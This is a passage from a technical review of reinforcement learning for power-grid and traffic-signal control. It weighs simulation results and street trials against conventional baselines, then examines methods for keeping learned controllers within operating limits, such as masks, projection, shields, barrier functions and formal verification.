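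The 2022 winner, from Fuxjäger and colleagues, combined a learned topology policy with a redispatch optimiser. It survived 82% of the time, against 75% for redispatch alone, and cut redispatch costs by 60%. The comparison agent could only redispatch, so some of this gain must come from switching itself. Pairing the same optimiser with a conventional topology search, like those at TenneT and Elia, would show how much the learning adds.

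That agent was trained with tree search, which simulates sequences of actions before choosing one. At each point, the search next explores the action with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average reward the search has found after taking this action, n is the number of times it has tried the action, and N is the total number of tries across all actions. P is the probability the learned policy assigns to the action, and c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has tried less often. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. An action with Q = 0.8, P = 0.1 and n = 49 scores 0.82. Another with Q = 0.7, P = 0.3 and n = 9 scores 1.0, so the search explores it next even though its average reward so far is lower.

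Zetto and colleagues tested tree search with and without a learned policy to guide it. On a standard grid with 14 substations, agents survived an average of 7,250 steps with the policy and 7,220 without it, although even then a network learned to copy the search's choices. With a simpler reward, their best version survived 98.4% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the best agent without tree search and 10.5% for doing nothing. These figures average the best point of each training run, so they somewhat overstate the agents' performance.

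The researchers suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may come more from search and physics-based rules than from the learned policy. Their experiment supports this for a small grid. But every method they compared was learned, except for doing nothing, so they can't say whether tree search beats an optimiser.

### Larger grids and missing rivals

National grids can have thousands of connection points, and learned controllers do much worse as the simulated grids grow. In RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues tested several standard RL algorithms, including PPO, which Kwesiga and colleagues used for their junction. They tested PPO alone and with either of two rules. One rule does nothing while all lines are below 95% of their limits, and the other uses those periods to restore the grid's original arrangement. The table shows average survival when the agent could choose among 50 preselected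 switching actions.

| Simulated grid | PPO alone | With the waiting rule | With the restoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, planned maintenance only | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with random line failures and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

The rules help on every grid, but even with them no agent comes close to running the larger grids for a month. Marchesini and colleagues limited training to 48 hours and used general-purpose algorithms, so a specialised competition entry would probably do better.

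Dividing control among several agents has worked on a small grid but not on a larger one. In Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues' *MARL2GRID-TR* (2026), each agent controls its own group of substations. On the 14-substation grid, the best team survived 79% of the time over two years of test data, compared with 38% for a single agent that could see the whole grid and 18% for doing nothing. The same method failed to control the topology of the 118-substation grid. A single substation there can have tens of thousands of arrangements, and a change that relieves one line may overload another far away. Random early switching also tends to end a run before the agents can learn much from it.

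Redispatch was easier. On the 118-substation grid, a single agent survived 67% of the time and a team of agents 58%, compared with 29% for doing nothing and 34% for a simple rule that reconnects lines. The comparison doesn't include the obvious rival, a redispatch optimiser. The one that Fuxjäger and colleagues used survived 75% of the time on a similar grid. The scenarios differ, so these figures don't show that the optimiser is better, but a grid operator would want to see the agent beat it.

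Agents also did worse when the researchers included operating limits in the training objective. On the 14-substation grid, the best team trained this way survived only 19% of the time, about the same as doing nothing. A high survival score from an agent trained without such limits may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance under the limits that operators face.

### Voltage control on a model of New England

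ISO New England, which runs the grid in six US states, helped test learned voltage control on a model of its own network. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the work, in which the policies controlled only simulated grids. The full model has about 21,000 connection points, which the team reduced to about 1,200 by merging points separated only by breakers.

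The researchers trained a policy on 20 selected failures of one or two components and tested it on 10 failures that were not in its training data. It brought the voltages back into range in a single step in all 5,000 test scenarios. This test is harder than Grid Mind's, which used a 14-point network, and the result suggests that a policy can handle some changes to the grid without retraining.

However, the study includes no conventional controller. Grid Mind's policy needed only two combinations of voltage settings, and a short list of fixed settings might have solved these cases too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* compared learned and conventional control in 2020, on grids of up to 500 points. It concluded that learned control did not yet consistently outperform conventional methods, and the New England results do not contradict this.

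Grid companies never know the electrical properties of their lines exactly, so in tests on smaller grids, Shi and colleagues trained policies on a model with errors of up to 20% in those properties and tested them on the correct one. The policies still fixed the voltages but were worse at limiting power losses.

They also moved far more equipment than they probably needed to. On a 200-point grid with 17 tap changers, which are mechanical switches that adjust a transformer's voltage, one policy moved 16 or 17 of them in 98% of cases. Each movement adds wear, but the reward didn't include it. Shi and colleagues then added a reward for every tap changer left alone, which reduced the movements, though the effect varied a lot between training runs. With the same reward, one policy never moved more than 11 tap changers, while another moved at least 11 in 87% of cases. An engineer who sets a limit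 in an optimiser doesn't face this variation.

### Signal control in simulation

Many traffic studies compare a learned policy only with fixed signal timings, which are easy to beat. Kwesiga and colleagues simulated an eight-phase junction and compared their policy with a stronger baseline, vehicle-actuated control, which is the usual method on American streets. They optimised the baseline's timings for the exact traffic in each test. The learned policy still cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement. Delay for straight-ahead traffic fell by 11–14% on the main street and by around 30% on the side street.

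Those results are for a traffic pattern that the policy had been trained on. When the researchers changed the pattern sharply, a policy trained only on the original one did worse than actuated control for eastbound traffic. A second policy, trained on three patterns, did better than actuated control on most movements and slightly worse on two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour each. The test was demanding because the researchers re-optimised the actuated timings for the new pattern but did not retrain either policy.

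The gain may come partly from better information, because the policy has vehicle counts for every lane, while actuated control only reacts to vehicles as they pass its detectors. MOVA, which also estimates delays and stops, would be a closer match. The tests also cover only demand from about half the junction's capacity to slightly above capacity. At quieter times the minimum greens largely determine the timings, and in heavy overload most phases run to their maximum, so the policy has less room to improve on the timings in both cases. Its average gain over a whole day would probably be smaller.

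In a simulation of five junctions in Taoyuan, Taiwan, the learned controller's advantage depended heavily on the baseline. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, trained policies on peak-hour traffic. With the policy that did best in the peak, journeys took 231 seconds on average, 40% shorter than under a fixed plan (384 seconds) and 13% shorter than under max-pressure (266 seconds).

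Late in the evening, with less than half as much traffic, the gap almost disappeared. Journeys took 124 seconds under that policy, 127 under max-pressure and 129 under the fixed plan. The policy had been trained with randomly varied turning proportions. Journeys took 130 to 136 seconds under policies trained without that variation, longer than under either conventional method. Huang and colleagues think these policies had memorised timings that suited the training traffic instead of learning to respond to queues.

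The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) reports a similar gain in a simulation of 12 junctions on Sheppard Avenue. Vehicles spent about 19% less time in the network than they did under the city's signal plan. But the summary doesn't give the date when engineers last retuned that plan, and part of the gain could come from replacing outdated timings.

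### Trials on real streets

There are results from live traffic in Germany, England and China. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK* reports the result of an earlier trial the institute ran in Lemgo, a town in north-western Germany. The English trials used Smart Junctions, VivaCity's RL system, which counts road users with cameras. VivaCity, Weaver Labs and TfGM's *Smart Junctions 5G* compares it with SCOOT in Salford, next to central Manchester. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local public programme, describes the Cambridge pilot and an earlier Salford result. The Chinese figures come from Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), an article on AI traffic lights in Beijing's Haidian district.

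| Site | Reported result | Compared with | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemgo | Travel times down about 10% | Not stated | Developer |
| Salford, one junction, 2021 | Journey times down 23% | Not stated | Local programme, about the company's trials |
| Salford, two neighbouring junctions | Journey times down 13% | SCOOT, same weekdays | Company |
| Salford, one pedestrian crossing | Journey times down 5% and 6% | SCOOT, same weekday | Company |
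| Cambridge | Journey times similar | Recalibrated MOVA | Company's chief executive |
| Beijing, 13 junctions | Speeds up about 21%, congestion index down about 19% | Before the system went live | Newspaper |

The two largest improvements come from the weakest comparisons. In Beijing, the system can lengthen a green by 1 to 15 seconds when a queue builds up, and Beijing Daily contrasts this with older signals that keep the same timings all day. Vehicle-actuated control, a much older method, would probably have achieved some of the same improvement. The newspaper mentions no control group, doesn't say how long the measurements lasted, and gives no results for the other six junctions in the scheme.

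Salford's 23% comes from a single junction, after four years of trials at 15 junctions in Greater Manchester, and may well be the best result of the 15. Lemgo's 10% is more modest, but the developer's page doesn't explain how it was measured. The follow-up project for several connected junctions in Bremerhaven ran only in simulation.

The later Salford trial is more informative because its report describes the method. Cameras read number plates before and after the junctions, and software matched them to calculate journey times. The analysts removed vehicles that seemed to have stopped or made a detour, then compared the learned system with SCOOT on the same days of the week. SCOOT adjusts its timings continuously, so it is a better baseline than a fixed plan, although the report doesn't say how recently engineers had calibrated it. The learned system performed better even though some of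 its sensors had communications problems.

However, the samples are very small. The two results for the pedestrian crossing appear to come from one Friday and one Wednesday under learned control. Traffic can easily differ by 5% from one Friday to the next. VivaCity, Weaver Labs and TfGM admit that some of their comparisons rest on little data, but they give no margin of error for the gains over SCOOT.

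Journey times measured from number plates also leave out pedestrians. A controller can speed up vehicles at a pedestrian crossing by making pedestrians wait longer. VivaCity designed its system to take account of pedestrians and cyclists, so this may not have happened, but we can't rule it out from the published journey times.

The Cambridge trial is the only one of these in which engineers had recalibrated the conventional system, and the learned system had no advantage there for motor traffic. VivaCity's chief executive, Mark Nicholson, called the MOVA system "top-performing" and said journey times were similar. His account is fairly credible, since a company has little reason to understate its own results. Connecting Cambridgeshire also reports significant benefits for walking and cycling, but gives no figures. Shorter waits for pedestrians and cyclists with no change in vehicle journey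 times would be a real improvement, but it could come from the cameras rather than the learned policy, since a conventional controller could also use better pedestrian detection.

This does not prove that tuning explains the gains elsewhere, because the junctions and traffic were different. But a city considering a learned system should find out what recalibrating its current one would achieve, since that is likely to be cheaper and carries less risk.

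### Why simulated gains may shrink

Simulation tests favour learned policies because researchers usually train and test them in the same simulator. The policy can adapt to that simulator's drivers or power flows, including any mistakes in how it represents them. MOVA and SCOOT were built for real roads and have no such advantage. Testing in a second, independently built simulator would remove some of this bias. Shi and colleagues ran a similar test by training policies on faulty grid data and testing them on correct data.

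Simulated traffic also tends to be more orderly than real traffic, where a van may block a lane or rain may make drivers slower to move off. A policy that treats a blocked lane as an ordinary queue could keep giving it green time that no vehicle can use. Kwesiga and colleagues, whose policy always received perfect vehicle counts, recommend further tests with poor data and failed sensors.

Power flows are easier to calculate than driver behaviour, but grid simulators also leave out a lot. Marchesini and colleagues list several gaps in RL2Grid. Its demand and weather data are synthetic. Its agents can make busbar connections that wouldn't be possible in a real substation, and its overloaded lines disconnect, whereas real operators would do almost anything to prevent the overload. The multi-agent version also omits detailed protection systems and the fast disturbances that follow a fault. These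 gaps make the task easier than real operation in some ways and harder in others.

Fuxjäger and colleagues expect smaller savings in practice than the 60% cut in redispatch costs they report. One reason is that operators would skip some switching actions that have little effect and redispatch instead. They argue that a much smaller saving would still be worthwhile because redispatch is so expensive. That is reasonable, but it makes the comparison with other topology tools more important, since those tools could achieve part of the same saving.

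A learned controller might also produce a larger gain on a neglected street than in simulation, because most simulations compare it with conventional timings that suit the simulated traffic, while many real junctions run on old plans and broken detectors. The city would benefit, but the gain would not be evidence that learned control works better than updating the plans and repairing the detectors.

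### What a fair trial would look like

A fair traffic trial would first retune the existing controller and give it the same working sensors as the learned one. The two would then alternate at the same junctions, as Traffic-R1 and manual control did. With before-and-after comparisons, such as Interstate 24's crash figures, it is hard to separate a controller's effect from everything else that changes in a year. Alternating avoids much of this problem because a new housing estate or a change in fuel prices affects both controllers about equally.

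Switching controllers at night keeps either from starting with queues left by the other. Each should run on the same number of Mondays, Tuesdays and so on, in random order, so that nobody can assign the easy days to a favourite. But alternating the controllers gives drivers no time to change their routes in response to a faster road. Measuring that response would require a longer trial in matched districts.

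A simple calculation shows how long the trial should last. Suppose average journey times vary by about 8% from day to day for reasons unrelated to the signals, and each controller runs for n days. If the days are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

8% × √(2/n)

With four days each, this is about 5.7%, so a true gain of 5% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. With 40 days each, it falls to 1.8%, and a 5% gain would be clear. The actual variation differs between junctions, and engineers can estimate it from past data before they start.

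The organisers should also choose the measures in advance. Average vehicle delay is not enough, because a controller can reduce it by neglecting a quiet side street, as the two left turns in Kwesiga and colleagues' simulation suggest. Pedestrian waiting times, bus delays and the longest waits on each approach would reveal such neglect. Someone other than the supplier should analyse the results, and the report should cover every junction in the trial, including those with no gain.

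Alternating days would be less useful on a grid, because the failures that matter most are rare and two controllers might never face the same one. Replaying recorded situations is a better option. Demand and weather don't depend on how the operator switches substations, so engineers can calculate fairly well how each controller's choice would have changed the power flows. This is much less reliable for traffic, where they would have to predict how drivers respond.

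In such a test, the learned controller, a current optimiser and a good rule-based agent would receive the same real forecasts and the same time to decide. A separate, more detailed simulator would then check every choice against the full N-1 list. The results should include redispatch costs, the number of switching operations and any broken limits. The decisions operators made at the time would provide another comparison.

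## Can operating limits be guaranteed whatever the network outputs?

Replaying recorded situations can show that a controller stayed within its limits in those situations, but new ones may differ. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to keep a controller within its limits whatever its neural network outputs. The simplest methods only make violations rarer, while the most ambitious come with a mathematical proof that the limits hold, usually for a simplified model or a short list of limits.

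### Limits that hold on average

The weakest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the controller breaks a limit. Training with this penalty makes violations less likely, but the controller may still break a limit if doing so brings enough reward elsewhere. On Interstate 24, the reward penalised abrupt drops between signs, but the developers still added a mask and guards.

Constrained RL separates the limit from the reward. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual form:

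maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T₋₁] ≤ B

Here cₜ is the safety cost of step t, for example 1 if a line is overloaded and 0 if not. T is the number of steps, B is the safety budget, and E is the average over many runs. Training commonly penalizes the safety cost and increases the penalty while the policy exceeds the budget. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) note that this process can be unstable and that the policy has less to learn from as violations become rare.

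Even if training succeeds, a limit on average overloads is a weak guarantee. Suppose the budget allows an average of one overloaded five-minute step per day. A policy can meet it with 99 days without overloads followed by a day with 100 overloaded steps, which is more than eight hours. In Grid2Op, the line would disconnect after three overloaded steps.

Tomashevskiy limits each action to the remaining budget divided by the remaining steps. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps to go, no action may use more than 0.1. But if an overload uses 1, this rule blocks every overload for about 90 steps and then, with the budget unused, allows one at almost every remaining step. Tomashevskiy also tightens the limit in risky conditions, which would reduce this effect. The proof that no action exceeds its limit assumes that a safe alternative exists in every situation. Several stronger methods need the same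 assumption.

### The signal logic unit in Lemgo

A junction has only a few signal phases, so engineers can list which are allowed at each moment. KI4LSA, the Fraunhofer project behind the trial in Lemgo, has tried two ways of enforcing such a list in LemgoRL, its simulation tool for training signal controllers.

*Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Müller, Rangras and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy that sends its requests to a separate traffic signal logic unit, which traffic engineers programmed in commercial signal-planning software. In the original version, the policy requests one of the junction's phases every second, and the unit either keeps the current phase or starts a transition to another. For example, the unit ignores a request that would cut pedestrians off before they have had their minimum green. It also times the yellow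 and all-red periods, so a faulty policy can't shorten them.

Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this check with an action mask. They drew the eight phases as a graph with an arrow for each permitted change, including an arrow from each phase back to itself. A rule f equals 1 when the signals may follow an arrow, given the phases so far (H) and how long each one lasted (D). The mask for phase i is

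mᵢ(t) = 1 if f((pₓ, pᵢ), H(t), D(t)) = 1 for at least one phase pₓ, and 0 otherwise

The software assigns zero probability to every phase with a mask value of 0. For instance, phase 2 gives green to east–west traffic and to pedestrians crossing the northern and southern arms. It must last at least 10 seconds, so six seconds into it, the mask allows only phase 2. To switch from phase 3 (east–west traffic without pedestrians) to north–south traffic, the signals must first spend more than six seconds in phase 1, which is red for everyone.

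The mask guarantees that the policy never selects a forbidden change, whatever its weights. Safety still depends on engineers having set the right times and on the equipment showing the right colours, and the conflict monitor checks the colours separately. A legal phase can also include partly conflicting movements, such as left turns that have to give way, so it is safe only if drivers yield when they should.

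Müller and Sabatelli trained five policies with each method in simulation. With the later check, two of the five got stuck at much poorer performance, while all five masked policies did well. When the best three policies from each method were compared, the longest wait for vehicles was 62 seconds with the later check and 53 with the mask, but the longest wait for pedestrians rose from 14.1 to 18.7 seconds with the mask. Every plan was legal, but the policies had learned to favour vehicles.

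Some policies also learned to abandon a signal change partway through. After the east–west queue had cleared, the signals went to all-red before serving the north–south road. If more east–west traffic arrived during those seconds, the signals went back to phase 3, so drivers on the north–south road saw the other road stop and then get green again. The researchers banned this sequence with an extra rule in the mask. The rule slightly increased vehicle delay but cut the pedestrians' wait to 14.8 seconds.

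The project later ran its controller at the real junction. In *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, Müller (2024) describes a safety layer that can be placed after the policy, inside it, or both. Müller reports a 10% cut in travel times, based on nine comparisons with the conventional controller in similar traffic, each lasting from one to several hours. In the slides, Müller doesn't say how often the safety layer intervened.

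### The nearest safe dispatch

Masks work less well for dispatch, because a power station's output can take any value within a range. Projection instead replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, define it as

Φ(x, u) = the action ũ that minimises ½‖ũ − u‖² subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0

where x is the present state, u is the policy's proposal and s contains the limits.

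Suppose a policy proposes 120 megawatts from one plant and 80 from another to supply a 200-megawatt load, but the first plant's line can carry only 100. Every dispatch that meets the load and stays within the line's limit has the form 100 − a and 100 + a, where a is zero or more. Its squared distance from the proposal is 2(20 + a)², which is smallest when a = 0. The projection therefore returns 100 and 100.

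If the engineers had included the line limit but forgotten the power balance, the method would have worked as designed and still left the load 20 megawatts short, because the nearest permitted dispatch would be 100 and 80 megawatts.

Now suppose the second plant can supply only 90 megawatts. The two plants together can deliver at most 190, so no safe dispatch exists and the projection has no solution. Supply must then be raised or demand cut by other means, such as starting a reserve plant or disconnecting some customers.

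Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe set is convex, meaning that any mix of two safe actions is also safe. This ensures that there is only one nearest safe action. The assumption holds for plant outputs in the linear dispatch problem, but not for topology switching, because a breaker can't be half open. Engineers often handle curved or irregular limits by using a convex region inside the true safe set, which rules out some safe actions.

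Projection can also make training harder. A proposal of 120 and 80 and one of 150 and 50 both become 100 and 100, so they earn the same reward, and training doesn't steer the policy away from the second, which was much further from safety. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of the correction.

### Simulating an action before allowing it

For switching, a shield can simulate each proposed action and block it if the result breaks a limit. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tests this in Grid2Op. A high-level policy proposes an action ã, such as disconnecting a line. The shield calculates the grid's next state f(s, ã) and allows the action only if

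the highest line loading in f(s, ã) ≤ ρ_max

The threshold ρ_max is normally 100% of a line's limit, but Malik's appendix gives 98% for these experiments. The policy's reward penalises overloads, but the shield enforces the threshold.

Malik trained the policies on a 14-substation grid, then tested them there with and without a forced line outage. Malik also ran them on a larger grid without retraining. "Flat RL" is a single policy that chooses actions directly, and safety-only control applies the shield to random or very simple choices. Each run lasted at most 200 steps.

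| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, normal | Flat RL | 164 | 92% | – |
| | Flat RL with shield | 188 | 89% | – |
| | Safety-only | 102 | 96% | – |
| 14 substations, line outage | Flat RL | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| | Flat RL with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
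| Larger grid | Flat RL | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| | Safety-only | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchy only | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| | Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

After an outage, flat RL runs lasted about three times as long with the shield, but the shield did not keep the lines within their limits. Malik calls these limits "hard invariants", yet peak loading with the shield still averaged 114%. One likely reason is that, according to the appendix, the shield does nothing after it blocks an action, so a line already overloaded by an outage stays overloaded. The main text says instead that the shield looks for the most similar safe action.

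The full system did much better after an outage, but its shield blocked only one action in every four runs, so most of the improvement must come from the policy. The shield's contribution is unclear because Malik doesn't report how the hierarchy did without it in this test.

On the larger grid, flat RL also survived every run, with almost the same peak loading as the full system. This undercuts Malik's conclusion that flat RL is insufficient. Each run also covered less than 17 hours of simulated time, compared with 28 days in RL2Grid. The grid's size is uncertain too, because Malik gives it 118 connection points but only 59 lines, too few to connect them all.

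### Limits that look further ahead

A one-step shield can allow a series of actions that are each safe but lead to a state with no safe action left. Hao and colleagues distinguish between a state that breaks no limit now and one from which the policy can respect the limits indefinitely. A good guarantee has to keep the controller in the second kind of state.

Control barrier functions are one way of doing this. Engineers choose a function h that is zero or positive in every acceptable state and negative in every other. The controller may take only actions for which

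h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(present state)

with α between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, since each new value is at least a fraction of the last. Suppose h is the spare capacity on a 100-megawatt line and α is 0.2. With 90 megawatts on the line, h is 10 and must be at least 8 after the next step, so the flow may rise to 92 but no further. The flow can approach the limit only gradually.

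The choice of h matters more than the formula. For example, a town might need 150 megawatts for the next two hours, with a line that can carry 100 and a battery that supplies the rest. The battery needs 100 megawatt-hours to last that long. If it holds exactly that much, a shield that checks only line loading would let a policy sell 10 megawatt-hours elsewhere, and the battery would run out 12 minutes early. A better h is the stored energy minus the energy the town still needs from the battery. With this h, the shield would block the sale.

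Engineers still have to prove that an allowed action exists in every state where h is zero or more, which is hard on a large grid. The proof also depends on the forecast, so if the peak lasts three hours, the battery will run out anyway. Markgraf and colleagues build the same foresight into projection by counting an action as safe only if some later sequence of actions could keep the system within every limit.

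*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) cites uses of these functions in robotics, autonomous driving and power-system stability. Malik also labels one filter a control barrier function but doesn't define the barrier function h for it, so the filter's good results are weak evidence for the method.

### Voltage controllers that settle down

Inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, can raise or lower the local voltage by adjusting their reactive power, which supports voltage without delivering net energy. But each inverter's adjustment changes the voltage that it and its neighbours are responding to. If they all overcorrect, the voltage swings back and forth.

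Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, rule this out through the mathematical shape of the learned controller. At each step, the inverters' reactive power q moves part of the way towards a target φ(v), which a neural network calculates from the voltages v:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + ε × [φ(v(t)) − q(t)]

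The voltages settle at a single steady point if two conditions hold:

- [φ(v) − φ(v′)] · [v − v′] ≤ 0 for any two sets of voltages v and v′
- ε < 1 and ε < 2 / (1 + L²‖X‖²)

Roughly, the inverters must on the whole reduce reactive power when voltages rise, and must not change it too fast. L measures how steeply the targets respond to voltage, and ‖X‖ measures how strongly reactive power affects voltage.

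For example, ε must be below 0.4 for a single inverter with L = 2 and ‖X‖ = 1. The inverter's target is minus twice the voltage error, and strong sunshine has pushed the voltage 9% too high. If the inverter jumps straight to each target (ε = 1), the error goes from 9% to −9%, then 27%, then −45%, and its size keeps growing until the inverter reaches the end of its range. With ε = 0.3, the error falls to 3.6%, then to about 3.1%, and settles at 3%.

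Yuan and colleagues meet the condition on φ by training a network that can represent only convex functions, which curve upwards like a bowl. They use the negative of the network's slope as the target. A convex function's slope never falls as its input rises, so the condition holds whatever weights training produces.

A stable controller can still let the voltage settle outside its limits. If the sunshine in the example had raised the voltage by 18%, the same controller would settle at 6%, outside a 5% limit. Yuan and colleagues don't include voltage limits among their constraints, partly because inverters may not have enough capacity to meet them. They only penalise deviations during training.

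The proof also uses a simplified, linear grid model. On the real, nonlinear grid, it guarantees only that voltages return to the steady point if they start close enough to it, and the researchers haven't worked out how close that is. Their software limits targets to each inverter's range, a step the theory leaves out. They tested the method with a nonlinear simulator on a model of the University of California, San Diego's campus grid, with 13 controlled solar plants.

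Earlier work used similar designs. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) built stability into the structure of a frequency controller and showed that reinforcement learning without this structure can produce unstable controllers. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) did the same for voltage controllers that use only local measurements.

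### Proving bounds on a trained network

Formal verification calculates how badly a finished network could break a limit for any input in a given range. Suppose a tiny network sets a plant's output to 50 + max(0, 0.8d − 60) megawatts, where demand d is between 60 and 100. Then 0.8d − 60 is between −12 and 20, so the output is between 50 and 70. If the plant's limit is 75, the output stays below it for every demand in the range, including those nobody tested.

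Larger networks are harder to verify because the bounds become loose. If one part of a network computes d and another computes −d, their sum is always zero, but bounding each part separately gives a range of −40 to 40. Modern verifiers use tighter, sloping bounds. If these don't settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into smaller and smaller cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

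*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applies this to networks that imitate a dispatch solver for the full, nonlinear power-flow equations. Each network takes the demand at every point and predicts all the voltages on the grid, and the researchers calculate line flows and plant outputs from those voltages. In one version, training also penalises the calculated worst case. The table gives the largest breach of a voltage limit, as a percentage of normal voltage, when each demand can range from 60% to 100% of its nominal value.

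| Connection points | Largest breach in 5,000 tests, with worst-case training | Proven bound, with worst-case training | Proven bound, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0% | 13% | 344% |
| 118 | 2% | 38% | 132% |
| 300 | 8% | 37% | 273% |
| 793 | 5% | 35% | 5,300% |

The true worst case lies between the largest breach found in testing and the proven bound, which on the largest grid means between 5% and 35%. The 5,300% figure for ordinary training is mainly a result of loose bounds and limited computing time. Worst-case training makes the bounds far more useful, but Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that 35% is still much too high for a real grid.

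Their abstract says they "successfully verify all operational constraints" on these grids. This means they calculated a bound for every type of limit, not that they proved the network stays within those limits. They did prove that the 57-point network never overloads a line, but on the larger grids the proven bounds still allow overloads.

The predicted voltages also don't correspond exactly to the demand that the neural network received, so a bound on the predicted line flows doesn't strictly bound the flows that customers would cause. On the 793-point grid, with worst-case training, total demand matched to within about 1.3%, but the average error at individual points was about 15%.

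A different design avoids this mismatch by having the network predict only generator settings and using ordinary power-flow software to calculate the rest. But the verifier can't analyze that calculation, so it can bound only the generator settings, not the line flows.

### Dispatch networks that repair their own answers

Other researchers design the network so that its final layers correct its answer. In the dispatch design in *Optimization Learning* (2025), one layer keeps each plant within its own range, the next adjusts the plants' output until supply equals demand, and a third secures the required reserve. The last two layers find a feasible dispatch whenever one exists.

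A common way to restore the balance is to have every plant use the same fraction of its spare capacity. Suppose two plants with capacities of 150 and 100 megawatts start at 100 and 60, and demand is 200. They are 40 megawatts short and have 90 to spare, so each uses 40/90 of its spare capacity, which brings them to about 122 and 78 megawatts. This takes almost no computing time, but it can overload a line, as it would here if the first plant's line could carry only 100 megawatts.

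Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, add a guarantee on cost. One network proposes a dispatch and another proposes multipliers like those in a solver's proof, which give a lower bound on the cost of any dispatch. The software then checks

(cost of the proposed dispatch − lower bound) / lower bound ≤ tolerance

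The town's minimum cost is $4,500 an hour, with 100 megawatts from a distant plant and 50 from its own. If a network proposes 98 and 52, the cost is $4,560. With the correct multiplier, the lower bound is $4,500 and the gap is 1.3%, so software with a tolerance of 2% accepts the dispatch. If the gap is too large, the software calls an ordinary solver. A bad prediction can therefore slow the process, but it can't push the cost above the minimum by more than the tolerance. On a European grid model with 9,241 connection points, this method solved large batches of problems up to 925 times faster than a conventional solver at a tolerance of 1%, and over 1,000 times faster at 2%.

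However, Klamkin and colleagues count a dispatch as "feasible" even if it overloads lines, and add a penalty of 150,000 to its cost for each unit of overload. A feasible dispatch always respects plant limits and the power balance. The cost check catches many avoidable overloads, because the penalty widens the cost gap. But on a grid with a total cost of 10 million, a 2% tolerance is worth 200,000, which is more than the penalty for one unit of overload, so a dispatch can pass the check while breaking a line limit.

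Local grids need nonlinear equations, and quick repairs are harder to find. *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) pulls an infeasible answer back towards a dispatch that is known to be safe:

corrected answer = safe dispatch + κ × (network's answer − safe dispatch)

The software finds the largest workable κ between 0 and 1 by repeatedly halving the interval. In the two-plant example, if the known safe dispatch is 95 and 105 megawatts, a proposal of 120 and 80 gives κ = 0.2 and is corrected to 100 and 100. With more plants, the result would usually differ from the safe dispatch nearest the proposal, but testing each value of κ only requires checking the limits. The method needs a safe dispatch to start from, which the researchers obtain from a simplified region inside the true limits.

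### Where the guarantees stop

These methods enforce only the limits that someone has written down. In traffic, the most important limits are about collisions, and a plan can satisfy them all and still serve drivers badly. The safety rules that Müller and Sabatelli describe set a maximum duration for each phase but no maximum wait for each road. Under those rules alone, the signals could alternate between phase 3 and all-red for as long as traffic kept arriving on the main road, and the side road would never get a green light. The reward discourages this, but only an extra rule that they added forbids it.

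A legal plan can also block the junction. If the road ahead is full, vehicles that enter on green stop in the middle and obstruct the cross traffic. The Lemgo policy receives data about the incoming lanes and the crossings but not about the roads leading away, so it may not detect the problem. Engineers could add an exit detector and a rule that withholds green when the exit is full. They could also add a maximum red time. But each added rule makes conflicts more likely, for example when a side road has reached its maximum red time and its exit is blocked. Somebody has to decide in advance which rule takes priority in such cases.

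A correctly written limit can also fail if the model used to enforce it is wrong. If a shield's grid model underestimates flows by 5%, a line shown at 98% of its limit is really at about 103%. A safety margin helps, but it leaves capacity unused whenever the model is right. Clearance times at junctions rely on a model too, of how fast vehicles move, and it may not fit a slow lorry on ice.

Most of these guarantees require much more computation under the N-1 rule. Malik describes no N-1 check. On a grid with 1,000 lines, adding one would mean calculating the flows for each action with all lines in service and again with each line missing. Comparing ten actions would take about 10,000 power-flow calculations, although engineers can often skip outages that clearly don't matter. Formal verification has the same difficulty because losing a line changes the equations behind the bound, and Giraud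 and colleagues allowed up to 300 seconds for a worst-case search on their larger grids.

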